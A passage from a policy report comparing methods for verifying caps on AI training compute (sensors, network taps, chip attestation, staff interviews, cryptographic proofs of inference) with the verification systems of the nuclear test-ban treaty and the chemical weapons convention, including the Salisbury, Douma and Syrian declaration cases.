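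Even a perfect re-run covers only the work that the operator declared. Baker and colleagues therefore combine re-runs with physical sensors to check whether the declared jobs account for everything the chips did. If those jobs account for only 60%, the inspectors ask about the other 40%.

The precision inspectors need depends on the cap. The site with 20,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in a month. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25, inspectors would have to account for roughly half of the site's work that month, which seems feasible. Under a cap of 10^24, they would have to account for 95%. If a violator spread the run over a year, they would have to account for 96% of the year's work even under the cap of 10^25. Baker and colleagues expect sensors and other devices outside the chips to leave substantial margins of error, so these methods suit high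 caps better than low ones.

### Tapping the network

The chips in a training run constantly exchange data, and a device on the connecting cables can copy a random sample of the traffic. Analysts then check whether the traffic fits the declared work. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which the network equipment produces commitments to all the traffic, for later checking in the neutral data centre.

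Inspectors can learn little from the network traffic if the operator encrypts it and keeps the key. A tap between racks of servers also captures only part of the traffic. To capture all of it, engineers would have to redesign the fast connections next to the chips. These connections are proprietary and sometimes sit in the same package as the chips. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy off-chip devices after perhaps only a few months of concentrated work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about network taps. Covering every AI chip closely would take millions of devices.

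Both sides have reason to fear a tap, since it could contain a hidden function for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, published designs that are the same for all parties, and taking apart a random sample of the taps. A state with a modest electronics laboratory could take part. Making taps does not require the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could oversee production together.

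### Reports signed by the chip

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. Secure boot is meant to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could record which code, data and model the chip used, and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing each other the data.

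Some leading AI chips already have versions of both features, and the UK AI Security Institute has used them in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. Almost any government could easily check a signature, but it is harder to know whether to trust the chip that produced it. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 across its own and AMD's products of this kind. Engineers often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

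Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and note that the techniques that might do so would destroy it. A state must therefore trust the chip's designer and manufacturer. American inspectors in China would have to trust Huawei's chips, Chinese inspectors in the United States would have to trust Nvidia's, and most other states would have to trust both.

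A chip that counted its own operations would measure compliance with a cap directly. Nvidia's H100 already has such counters, but Ansari notes that they were designed for finding faults and that software can access them. Ansari says secure metering still needs research, and cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, followed by four more years for enough of the new chips to enter use.

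### Talking to the staff

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Inspectors could interview staff regularly, which would also give potential whistleblowers a chance to speak privately with an outsider. As with hidden sites, the large number of people involved helps. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

Interviewers need to know the language and enough about the technology to notice an inconsistent answer. Interviews also depend on employees being free to speak, and a violator could restrict the secret work to a small, loyal group. Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved, which would weaken these methods over time. They suggest that states with weak intelligence services could rely on those of stronger states, because the United States would have its own reasons to catch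 China cheating, and vice versa.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a computation took place as described even if the operator, its staff and its chips can't be trusted. The operator commits to a particular model and attaches a proof to each reply. Anyone with the commitment can then check that the model produced the reply, without seeing the model's internal numbers.

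Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to be very useful. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that preparing the commitment takes about 39 minutes and then covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 19 megabytes. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary computer could check about 4,000 proofs a day.

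Proving a reply takes about 72 times as much GPU time as producing it normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Proving every reply from a site with 20,000 chips would require more than a million additional chips, while proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to the site's compute. Inspectors could use much less, because proofs for a few hundred randomly chosen replies would reveal whether the operator had falsified even 1% of the site's replies.

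The equipment needed is modest. FlashProve's prover runs on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a machine with about 290 gigabytes of ordinary memory. *Sable* (2026) describes another single-GPU system, which needs up to 72 gigabytes of GPU memory for a text of 16,384 tokens.

### Is it enough to prove inference?

FlashProve proves that a model produced a reply, but checking a training cap requires evidence that no training above the cap took place. An operator could supply valid proofs for its declared replies while other chips in the same hall trained a forbidden model. Ansari places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature methods.

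Some agreements might avoid the problem by declaring certain sites inference-only. Kimpson argues that if an operator must declare every job, a monitor only has to recognise the permitted work, and inspectors can investigate anything else as an anomaly. Baker and colleagues had argued in 2025 that the distinction between training and inference is too coarse to fully answer any of their questions, particularly if a treaty allows some kinds of training or forbids some uses of finished models.

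The two positions are compatible because they concern different rules. Baker also helped to write the study of whole-site power, which describes metering as a promising part of verification. Current sensors and a site meter look like the right tools for a site where all training is banned, but they are not enough where small training runs are legal. An inference-only site can also contribute to training elsewhere by generating text that another model learns from, and neither a power meter nor a proof of inference would show where that text went. Proofs would still let inspectors establish how much of the site's work was genuine inference without building a trusted cluster to repeat it.

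### Who could do the checking

The table compares what each method requires of a state. Some of the skills might also help a state build AI, which is a separate concern.

| Method | To run it | To audit someone else's use of it | Whom a state must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts and seals | Technicians with a right of entry | A second count of a random sample | Makers of seals and cameras |
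| Current sensors on chips | Electronics and AI engineers, with several days' access | Raw recordings, and difficult test cases | Sensor maker, and the witness to the reference |
| Site power meter | Electrical engineer and signal analyst | Raw readings, and a plan of the power equipment | Meter maker and guards |
| Re-running work | AI engineers and a secure cluster | A say in which samples to run | Chip designer and the cluster's other guards |
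| Network taps | Network engineers, special devices and any decryption keys | A laboratory that can dismantle taps | Tap maker |
| Chip-signed reports | Cooperation from chip companies | Chip designs and a hardware-security laboratory | Chip designer and manufacturer |
| Interviews | Interviewers who know AI and the language | Transcripts or a seat in the room | Staff, and the operator not to silence them |
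| Proofs of inference | GPUs, and about 72 times the normal computing cost | Cryptographers who can read formal proofs | Whoever audited the checking program |

Any official can read a result such as "no alarm" or "proof valid", but it takes expertise to understand how little it shows. A monitor can report "no alarm" because it is unable to detect the activity it is meant to catch, and "proof valid" applies only to the jobs for which the operator offered a proof.

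The case that a state needs no expertise is strongest for proofs, because any state can run the checking program on its own computer. FlashProve partly supports this. Its developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that a valid proof implies a true statement about the model. They also wrote a slow checking program in Lean, which agreed with the fast one on every test. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the published paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. Someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out, so a state without the expertise to do this must rely on someone else.

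Checking hardware takes more expertise. Harack and colleagues hope that mutual checking could solve the problem of who watches the watchers, but they say this depends on "a set of competent actors". The parties would have to inspect each other's code and devices and keep watching the equipment for tampering. A state without the necessary engineers could sit on the governing board of a neutral data centre and still contribute nothing to its security. It would have to hope that the competent members were rivals who would expose each other's cheating.

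Proofs reduce how much expertise a state needs and change when it needs it. Checking a current sensor properly takes a competent witness for every new reference recording. The software that checks proofs needs a careful audit once and again after any change, and each audit covers every site that uses that software. A country with a few good cryptographers could take part in the audit and then check proofs at home without asking anyone's permission, but it has no comparable way to examine a finished Nvidia or Huawei chip.

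## The nuclear test ban: the same data for every state, with judgement left to each

Most states lack the engineers or the access to run the AI checks described so far, so they would see only the results. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty tries to narrow this kind of gap. It bans all nuclear explosions, gives every member the raw measurements from a worldwide monitoring network, and leaves each government to judge what the measurements show.

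The treaty opened for signature in 1996. According to CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), 187 states have signed it and 178 have ratified it. It can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of those have not. A preparatory commission in Vienna already runs the monitoring, with 340 staff and a 2025 budget of $139 million. The commission is generally known as CTBTO, after the organisation it will become.

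### From the monitoring station to the capital

The planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) counts 293 stations as certified at the end of 2025. Of the planned stations, 170 detect shaking of the ground, 11 detect sound in the oceans and 60 detect very low-pitched sound in the air. The other 80 sample the air for radioactive particles, and 40 of these also test for radioactive gases such as xenon.

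Satellite and land links carry the measurements to the International Data Centre in Vienna. As CTBTO's *International Data Centre* explains, computers first search each station's data for signals and then work out which signals came from the same event. Analysts review the results. States receive them in stages:

| Time after the event | What states receive | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | First automatic list of events | Main seismic stations and ocean stations |
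| 4 hours | Second automatic list | Adds auxiliary seismic stations and low-frequency sound |
| 6 hours | Third automatic list | Adds data that arrived late |
| Within 2 days | Reviewed bulletin | The same kinds of data, checked by analysts |
| Days to weeks | Reports on radioactivity | Air samples, once the wind has reached a station |

Host states own and operate the stations, so a host might try to alter its data. Digital signatures and satellite time stamps guard against tampering while the data travel to Vienna.

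A state can set up a National Data Centre to study the data it receives and advise the government. An existing earthquake institute or radiation agency usually serves as the centre. The centre can use the analysis from Vienna, the raw recordings or both.

### Why Vienna does not announce a nuclear test

Under the treaty's protocol, final judgements on the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties" (CTBTO, 2023). One reason is that ground and sound waves show where an event happened and can help to tell an explosion from an earthquake, but can't reliably show that an explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gas could prove it, but they may take weeks to reach a station, and analysts then have to use weather data to work out where the air came from.

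The other reason is political, because announcing a nuclear test means accusing a government of breaking a treaty. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history of the negotiations by a campaigner who followed them in Geneva, reports that some non-aligned states wanted the centre to name violations. Most delegations thought only states could make that judgement, and the dispute didn't last.

The centre may still do much of the analysis. It screens out events that look natural or like non-nuclear human activity, and gives each event a numerical score for how well it fits the screening criteria. This leaves a list of events that the centre could not rule out. Any party may ask the centre to apply that party's own criteria instead. It may also ask experts in Vienna to help identify the source of a particular event, free of charge within reason. The result counts as the requesting state's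 product, but every other party can see it.

Once the treaty is in force, a party can also request an on-site inspection. The inspectors will report facts, and an Executive Council of 51 member states will consider whether anyone broke the treaty.

### Sweden and the Group of Scientific Experts

Sweden decided against building nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but its defence research institute kept studying how to detect other countries' tests. It ran its own group of seismometers at Hagfors from around the end of that decade, and its scientists had many Soviet tests to practise on. Cohen and Levinthal would expect a country to become a good judge of other people's research by doing its own, as Sweden did.

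In 1976 Sweden helped found the Group of Scientific Experts, which brought together seismologists from nuclear and non-nuclear states at the disarmament talks in Geneva. Johnson writes that non-nuclear and non-aligned states insisted on creating it, partly to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Swedish scientists chaired the group for its first 20 years, and it held three large trials of possible monitoring networks. By the time treaty negotiations opened in 1994, many of the technical delegates had known each other for years.

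*Detect and deter* (2011), which Ola Dahlman, one of the chairmen, later wrote with three co-authors, argues that states have an interest in raising their own readiness because the treaty leaves them to assess compliance. Sweden is an encouraging example for a middle-sized state that wants to do this, but a less helpful one for a poor state, since Sweden was rich and already had a defence laboratory.

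### How much should the centre interpret?

The negotiators agreed that states would make the final judgement but disagreed about how much help states should get with it. The United States, the only country that had run a prototype, wanted the treaty's data centre to process the measurements, publish a list of detected events and leave all interpretation to governments. It argued that doing more would usurp governments' responsibility.

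The G-21, a group of non-aligned states, wanted reports that governments with few specialists could use, including at least a preliminary identification of clearly natural events. Few states could analyse the raw data quickly and regularly, so most could not have exercised the formal right to judge that the American plan would have given them all.

The argument was sharpest in February 1996, over cost. Ralph Alewine, the American scientist who coordinated this part of the talks, set out three options and presented the one closest to the American position as the cheapest. Other delegates pointed out that it was cheapest only for the organisation. It would be the most expensive option for states that wanted to take a full part in decisions, because each would have to do at home the work that the organisation in Vienna had not done.

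Germany then became the first Western ally to oppose the United States publicly on this. It had the technical knowledge to argue that the three options differed only in how much filtering they involved, and that using the centre's experts would cost less in the long run. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, based a compromise on Alewine's middle option. It included standard screening, screening to each state's own criteria and technical help. The United States accepted it in May 1996. The G-21 had made the case first, but support from a wealthy state with its own experts probably helped.

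### Evidence that only some states have

A second dispute concerned national technical means, such as spy satellites. The United States wanted governments to be free to use any information from these when they asked for an inspection. It pointed to Iraq's nuclear programme, much of which international inspectors had missed before 1991. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records that the American side also argued that a violator could study a public network and design a test to escape it, but could not do the same with methods it knew nothing about.

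China and Pakistan led the opposition. Many non-aligned governments shared China's objections, although China was a nuclear power and not typical of states without good intelligence. They argued that only a few states would have the information, and that those states could choose what to reveal and whom to accuse. Pakistan's foreign minister said such information could be "subjective, selective and unreliable". China and Pakistan both said that false American intelligence had already harmed them. They also feared that a treaty might make spying respectable.

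China proposed instead that the international network include satellites, with every party receiving the images. Most delegations agreed that the images would be useful but were unwilling to pay for the satellites. Others tried to limit the advantage of well-equipped states. France suggested giving national information a different weight from the network's data, South Africa wanted the organisation to evaluate national information, and Iran would have allowed it only as a supplement. The United States rejected these compromises and said that the treaty could fail over the issue.

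The final text largely gave the Americans what they wanted. No party "shall be precluded from using information obtained by national technical means of verification", as long as it respects international law, including the sovereignty of states. Russia understood this condition to exclude espionage. The text also gives all parties "the equal right of verification", whatever their technical and financial capabilities. Under that right, every party can use the shared data and request an inspection, but no party has to share its satellite photographs.

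China won a concession under which an inspection will need 30 of the Executive Council's 51 votes. Even if all 17 members from Europe and North America voted in favour, they would need at least 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Middle East, and an abstention would have the same effect as a vote against. A state with good intelligence therefore has a practical reason to want poorer states to be able to check its evidence.

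### How many states use the data

In August 2025, 153 of the 187 signatories had access to the data, with about 2,000 authorised users between them. The other 34, nearly one in five, had no access. The CTBTO acknowledges that some of the 153 make little use of their access. Its figure for National Data Centres is less exact, because the total of more than 100 linked by its communications network includes tsunami warning centres.

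Keeping people and equipment is harder than paying for the data. The standard reports are free, and members share the organisation's costs on the UN's scale, where the lowest rate is 0.001%, or roughly $1,400 a year on the 2025 budget. Since 1999 CTBTO has trained more than 12,700 data-centre staff and station operators, over six times the number of current data users. Station operators may not need an account, but the gap suggests that many trained people have moved on.

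CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative* describes a programme, begun in 2022, that sets up secure accounts, trains staff and installs computer systems in the least developed, landlocked and small island states. The states also get free software for analysing seismic recordings and radiation measurements and for tracing air movements. By the end of 2025, 13 states had opened or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived data centres and 19 had received equipment. Some of the data centres had therefore stopped operating before the programme revived them, but CTBTO doesn't say how many.

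CTBTO's *National Data Centre Capacity Building* describes a two-week course in Vienna in 2012, where 25 experts, mostly from Africa, learned to find an explosion hidden among other signals. The national centres also hold a yearly exercise, led by Germany's centre, in which a natural event stands in for a nuclear test, so that a government can check its analysts' skills before it needs them.

Poor states also have trouble maintaining the stations they host. The treaty makes each host pay for running its auxiliary seismic stations, which CTBTO calls a significant challenge for developing countries whose stations don't belong to a larger network. Two Indonesian stations resumed operating only in 2025, and others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to stabilise them.

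### A North Korean test, seen from a poor country

Suppose that a poor country far from Korea has one seismic station, two seismologists and an account in Vienna. Locating an underground explosion means finding four unknowns: its latitude, longitude, depth and time. The arrival of the first wave at each station gives one equation:

arrival time = time of the explosion + travel time from the explosion to the station

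One arrival time isn't enough to work out an event's latitude, longitude, depth and time. If their station detected the event, the seismologists could roughly estimate its location from the wave's direction and the delay before slower waves arrived. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a magnitude of only 4.1. The data centre in Vienna located it with detections from 22 stations, but the country might well have recorded nothing. The sixth test, in September 2017, had a magnitude of 6.1, with waves about 100 times as large. A single distant station could have detected that test but located it only roughly.

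With Vienna's data, the two seismologists would have had 22 equations for the first test. Having more equations than they need lets analysts estimate their error and spot a station whose data don't fit the rest. Analysts in Vienna narrowed the location to 880 square kilometres, the area of a circle with a 17-kilometre radius. For the sixth test they had data from 189 stations and narrowed it to 109 square kilometres, equivalent to a radius of about 6 kilometres. The improvement came partly from new stations and partly from the stronger explosion.

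The country's seismologists could have checked these figures by remeasuring the arrival times from the raw recordings and recalculating the location with the free software, which also accepts data from networks outside the treaty. They could also have looked for signs of an explosion, such as surface waves that are weak for the size of the event. By the second day they could have told their minister that somebody had probably set off a large explosion in North Korea, and that they had checked this themselves.

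They could not yet have said that it was nuclear. Radiation stations also detected the 2006 test, and that evidence again came through Vienna. If the treaty had been in force, this delay could have mattered, because the Executive Council has to vote within 96 hours of a request for an inspection. A state could wait for evidence of radioactivity before making its request, but the aftershocks and short-lived gases that inspectors look for would be fading in the meantime.

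These tests were also easy cases in that North Korea announced all six, so no government had to choose between the data and a denial. They are good evidence that the network can detect and locate an explosion, but much weaker evidence of how a poor state would judge a disputed one.

### A shared data centre for AI evidence

An AI agreement could copy much of this. A secretariat could send every party the same satellite images, power readings and chip records, along with its own analysis and the software used to produce it. It could screen out sites whose power use fitted their declared work and leave governments to argue about the rest. Parties could also set their own assumptions, as they can in Vienna. In the dispute over the 20,000 chips, for example, each party could choose what share of peak performance to assume.

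The greatest difference is that evidence of a nuclear test can leave a country without its government's permission. North Korea never signed the test ban, but stations in dozens of countries picked up waves from its explosions. A large AI site is visible from above, but current sensors, network taps and re-runs all need the operator or its government to let someone in. A state that refused could leave the shared database almost empty, and its refusal would be suspicious but wouldn't prove anything. Even with permission, the evidence might come from a single meter next door to the operator, without 21 other stations whose readings could contradict it.

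Secrecy would also make equal access harder. Scientists already exchange earthquake recordings, and 22 states have agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings. But few governments would let 186 others read the records of their AI companies' work. Power readings and chip counts are better candidates for sharing, though they provide weaker evidence about training.

Seismologists also have the advantage of earthquakes to analyse every day. Countries employ them for reasons unrelated to arms control, and so get the test-ban expertise fairly cheaply. The nearest equivalents for AI are probably the engineers who run national computing centres and electricity grids. They would need recordings to practise on, and Kimpson's recordings, from one chip, are a small start. A group of experts could begin collecting more before any treaty exists, as the seismologists did 18 years before negotiations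 on the test ban began.

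## Chemical weapons: a few approved laboratories and findings that most states cannot repeat

The test-ban organisation can send the same seismic recording to every government. A soil sample from the site of a gas attack is harder to share, because testing uses it up and few laboratories can find traces of a nerve agent in it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends such samples to a small group of national laboratories that it has tested and approved, called designated laboratories, and most of its 193 members see only the results.

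The OPCW oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned the production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons since 1997. Its secretariat can name those responsible for some attacks, whereas the test ban leaves such judgements to governments.

### From the site to the report

Inspectors may take soil, metal fragments, surface wipes or blood. They seal each sample in a numbered container and record every handover. This record, called the chain of custody, should show that nobody could have swapped or altered the sample on the way. The convention lets an inspected state keep a portion of every sample so it can run its own analysis and challenge the result.

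The OPCW's own laboratory, near The Hague, checks the seals and divides the samples. It also prepares blanks, which are similar material without weapons chemicals, and controls, to which its chemists have added known chemicals. If a laboratory finds a nerve agent in a blank, something has probably contaminated its equipment. If it misses the chemical in a control, its failure to find that chemical in a real sample is weak evidence that the chemical is absent.

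At least two designated laboratories then analyse the portions without knowing which ones came from the site. They report the chemicals they identified and the supporting measurements to the secretariat, which compares their results and reports to the members. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that the organisation does not disclose which laboratories work on a case. This secrecy protects the chemists from pressure, but it also prevents a suspicious government from learning whether the laboratories belonged to its rivals.

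Using two laboratories guards well against analytical mistakes. If each wrongly identified a nerve agent in one case in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would do so in only one case in 10,000. The second laboratory does not help if somebody swapped the sample before the OPCW divided it, because both would correctly analyse the wrong material. A government that accepts a finding therefore relies on the chain of custody as well as the chemistry. If the report also blames someone, the government also relies on an inference from the chemical to the culprit.

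### The proficiency test

Laboratories earn designation through regular tests. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples by adding chemicals linked to weapons, such as those that remain when a nerve agent breaks down. Each participant receives the samples along with blanks and controls, according to a conference presentation by Atas. Participants have 15 days to identify the added chemicals and submit a report with their evidence.

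The latest test ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and used seven chemicals (OPCW, 2026). A laboratory earned an A for identifying all seven with sufficient data, a B for six, a C for identifying more than it missed, and a D for identifying fewer than half. A laboratory fails if it reports a weapons chemical that is not in the sample.

Twenty-five states entered 32 laboratories. One from South Korea prepared the samples and one from Spain helped to evaluate the results, and both received an A for this work. Of the rest, 25 regular participants earned 12 As, eight Bs, three Cs and two Ds, and five took part on trial without a grade.

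Most of the laboratories that did not receive an A had found the chemicals but had not proved it. Seven of the eight that received a B reported all seven chemicals but had too little data for one. Hungary's military laboratory also reported all seven, but it received a D because it had too little data for any of them. The test therefore measures whether a laboratory can convince other chemists, which it would have to do if a government disputed its findings.

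To gain designation, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests. It must normally take a test every year to keep its status. A single C can lead to suspension, during which it receives no real samples.

### Where the laboratories are

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 states, or one in eight OPCW members. The table sorts them by the OPCW's regional groups. The Western group includes Australia, Türkiye and the United States.

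| Regional group | Designated laboratories, March 2026 | States that have one |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 13 |
| Asia | 10 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 |

Four of the 29 laboratories were under suspension. Judging by the grades, they were in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. That would leave 25 laboratories in 21 states able to receive samples. The only two in the Eastern European group would be Russian. If the Director-General drew two of the 25 at random, both would come from the Western group about 30% of the time.

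Fewer states can analyse blood and urine, which requires more sensitive instruments. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) lists 18 laboratories in 14 states, none of them in Africa or Latin America.

Africa briefly had a designated laboratory. The forensic institute of Algeria's gendarmerie became the continent's first in 2024, according to an OPCW bulletin. Diplomat Magazine reports that a German military laboratory helped it under a 41-month partnership. By March 2026 the institute was no longer on the list, which gives no reason. Missed tests or poor grades could explain its removal, and it did not take part in the latest test.

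The OPCW also runs a British-funded training scheme, which began in 2019. OPCW (2023) reports that six laboratories in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria practised on simulated tests and attended courses in Finland and Spain. Between March 2022 and May 2023, five of the six took official tests and improved their performance. Chemists from Kenya and Nigeria had another week of training in March 2024. OPCW (2024) lists a designated laboratory in Africa as a goal of the project.

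The scheme has not yet achieved that goal. In the latest test, South Africa's laboratory and the laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug agency each earned a B, and one Moroccan laboratory earned a C. Another Moroccan laboratory, taking part on a trial basis, identified all seven chemicals. Kenya's government chemists, also on trial, scored on three of the seven. Tanzania's government chemists reported six chemicals but scored on none. Several African states are therefore close to the standard, but they would have to reach it three times in a row and then maintain it. Cohen and Levinthal's warning that a firm falls behind when it stops investing seems to apply to these laboratories too.

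### Salisbury: a rare poison and a disputed control

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain's defence laboratory at Porton Down identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The British government blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

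An OPCW team took blood from the Skripals and a police officer who had also fallen ill, and collected samples around the city. It also took portions of Britain's samples for comparison. In April the OPCW reported that designated laboratories had confirmed Britain's identification, and that the agent was very pure. The public summary named neither the chemical nor a culprit, but every OPCW member could read the full report, which named the chemical.

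Russia wanted access to the samples and a joint investigation. The OPCW's Executive Council voted down its proposal for a joint investigation, with six votes in favor, 15 against and 17 abstentions. Ten days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the Swiss laboratory in Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating drug that the United States had once made into a weapon, and that the OPCW had left this out of its report.

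The OPCW replied that the chemical, which is used to make BZ, came from a control its own laboratory had prepared to test the other laboratories' work, not from the Salisbury samples. This fits the usual procedure, in which every batch contains material that did not come from the site. A government that still had doubts could have asked to see the OPCW's record of preparing the control, even if it had no chemists of its own.

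Chemical analysis could not establish who had used the poison. Its high purity suggested that it came from a well-equipped laboratory, but chemists outside Russia had also made small amounts of related compounds. Based on police work and intelligence, Britain later charged three men whom it identified as Russian military intelligence officers.

### Douma: a common chemical and two cylinders

The second case began on 7 April 2018, when dozens of people died in an attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Syrian government forces and their Russian allies took control of the town within days. OPCW inspectors first reached the site two weeks after the attack, and they collected more than 100 samples.

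The designated laboratories found no nerve agents, but they did find organic compounds containing chlorine. In March 2019 the OPCW's fact-finding mission concluded there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, probably chlorine gas. Chlorine use is much harder to prove than Novichok use, because the gas disperses and reacts with whatever it touches, and household bleach can leave some of the same compounds. The mission therefore relied heavily on witnesses, videos, medical information and two gas cylinders found in apartment buildings.

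Russia and Syria said that rescue workers had staged the attack. In an engineering assessment leaked in May 2019, the OPCW inspector Ian Henderson argued that the cylinders were more likely placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. Another inspector complained in a leaked message that a draft report left out how low the measured levels of chlorine compounds were, in some cases a few parts per billion. The objection was serious because such small traces could have had an ordinary source.

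The Director-General, Fernando Arias, replied in February 2020 that both men had incomplete information. He said one had never belonged to the fact-finding mission, and the other had left before it did most of its analysis. Even if this was true, Arias was responding more to the critics' roles in the investigation than to their arguments.

A separate OPCW team gave a fuller answer in January 2023, after two years on the case. The team considered data from 70 samples and statements from 66 witnesses, used modelling by outside experts, and examined whether someone had staged the attack. It concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people it could name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* gives the standard of proof as "reasonable grounds", which is lower than a criminal court would require.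 The investigation is stronger evidence than the 2019 report because the team tested the rival explanation directly, though a sceptical government still had to trust the OPCW's choice of experts.

### What a state without a laboratory could check

| Reliance | Salisbury | Douma | Possible check without a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Strong, since the agent was rare and the blood samples were fresh | Weaker, since the compounds had other possible sources | Ask a university chemist to read the measurements, and request quantities and results for the controls |
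| Chain of custody | The OPCW took its own samples, but Britain controlled the sites | Good after collection, but others had controlled the site for days before | Compare seal numbers, times and handover records |
| Inference about who did it | Came from British police and intelligence | Came from witnesses, engineering and military information | Ask engineers to study photographs, and ask the secretariat how it tested other explanations |

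A designated laboratory would have been of limited help in these disputes. Russia and Britain both have such laboratories and still disagreed, mainly about matters that a laboratory could not settle. A state with only a good chemist, an engineer and a lawyer could have asked most of the useful questions. Getting answers was harder, because the secretariat had promised confidentiality to witnesses and laboratories, and no outsider could examine Douma as it was in April 2018.

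Experience running a laboratory would still have helped, since someone who has prepared control samples would probably have understood the OPCW's reply about BZ at once. A small state might gain that experience more cheaply by taking the proficiency test on trial, even if it never expected to earn designation.

### Letting the secretariat name the attacker

Until 2017, a joint body of the United Nations and the OPCW could identify who had carried out chemical attacks in Syria. It closed after Russia vetoed an extension in the Security Council. In June 2018, three months after the Salisbury attack, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 at a special session to give the task to its secretariat. Russia argued that the decision went beyond the convention and that it took over a role belonging to the Security Council. The decision's supporters wanted to prevent a single veto from protecting an attacker.

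The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. OPCW (2026) lists five reports since then. Four blame the Syrian armed forces and one blames the Islamic State group. The latest, from January 2026, covers an attack on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016. EEAS's *Syria* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, summarises the finding that a military helicopter released a cylinder of chlorine, injuring 35 people the team could name. Members waited more than nine years for this finding, and a government with a sanctions vote in two weeks could not wait that long.

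The first report had the greatest political effect. It blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities behind those attacks, declare any others it still had, and resolve the gaps in its earlier declarations. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, to stand for the Council and to hold office. Newsday notes that no member had faced this penalty before.

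The vote was 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to the Oman Observer. The remaining 57 members took no part, so more states abstained or stayed away than voted in favour. Some may have doubted the evidence, while others may have wanted to avoid offending either side, but the totals don't show how many had each reason. The Syrian government kept denying everything. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* reports that it called a later finding, about a chlorine attack on Saraqib, "fabricated".

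Giving the secretariat this task spared poorer states from choosing between rival governments' accusations, but it also drew the secretariat into those governments' disputes. In November 2025 a Chinese diplomat complained that the OPCW was becoming more politicised and that its members now resorted to votes too readily (China Daily, 2025). The complaint has some basis, because a finding that members accept by majority vote carries less weight with the minority. But if findings had required consensus, Syria could have blocked any finding against itself.

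### Syria's declaration and the weapons missing from it

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and declared its chemical weapons. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that Syria gave up. The secretariat then spent more than a decade questioning whether the declaration was complete. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) records 26 issues raised since 2014, seven of which had been resolved by May 2026.

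The secretariat made more progress after the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities agreed to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the secretariat now had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and taken 19 samples. Analysis of the contents of some buried barrels found two chemical warfare agents. In May a team also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

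Cooperation did not solve every problem. In January 2026 inspectors went to a site near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that they were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The designated laboratories cannot analyse the missing cylinders, so the secretariat has to wait for the results of Syria's own investigation.

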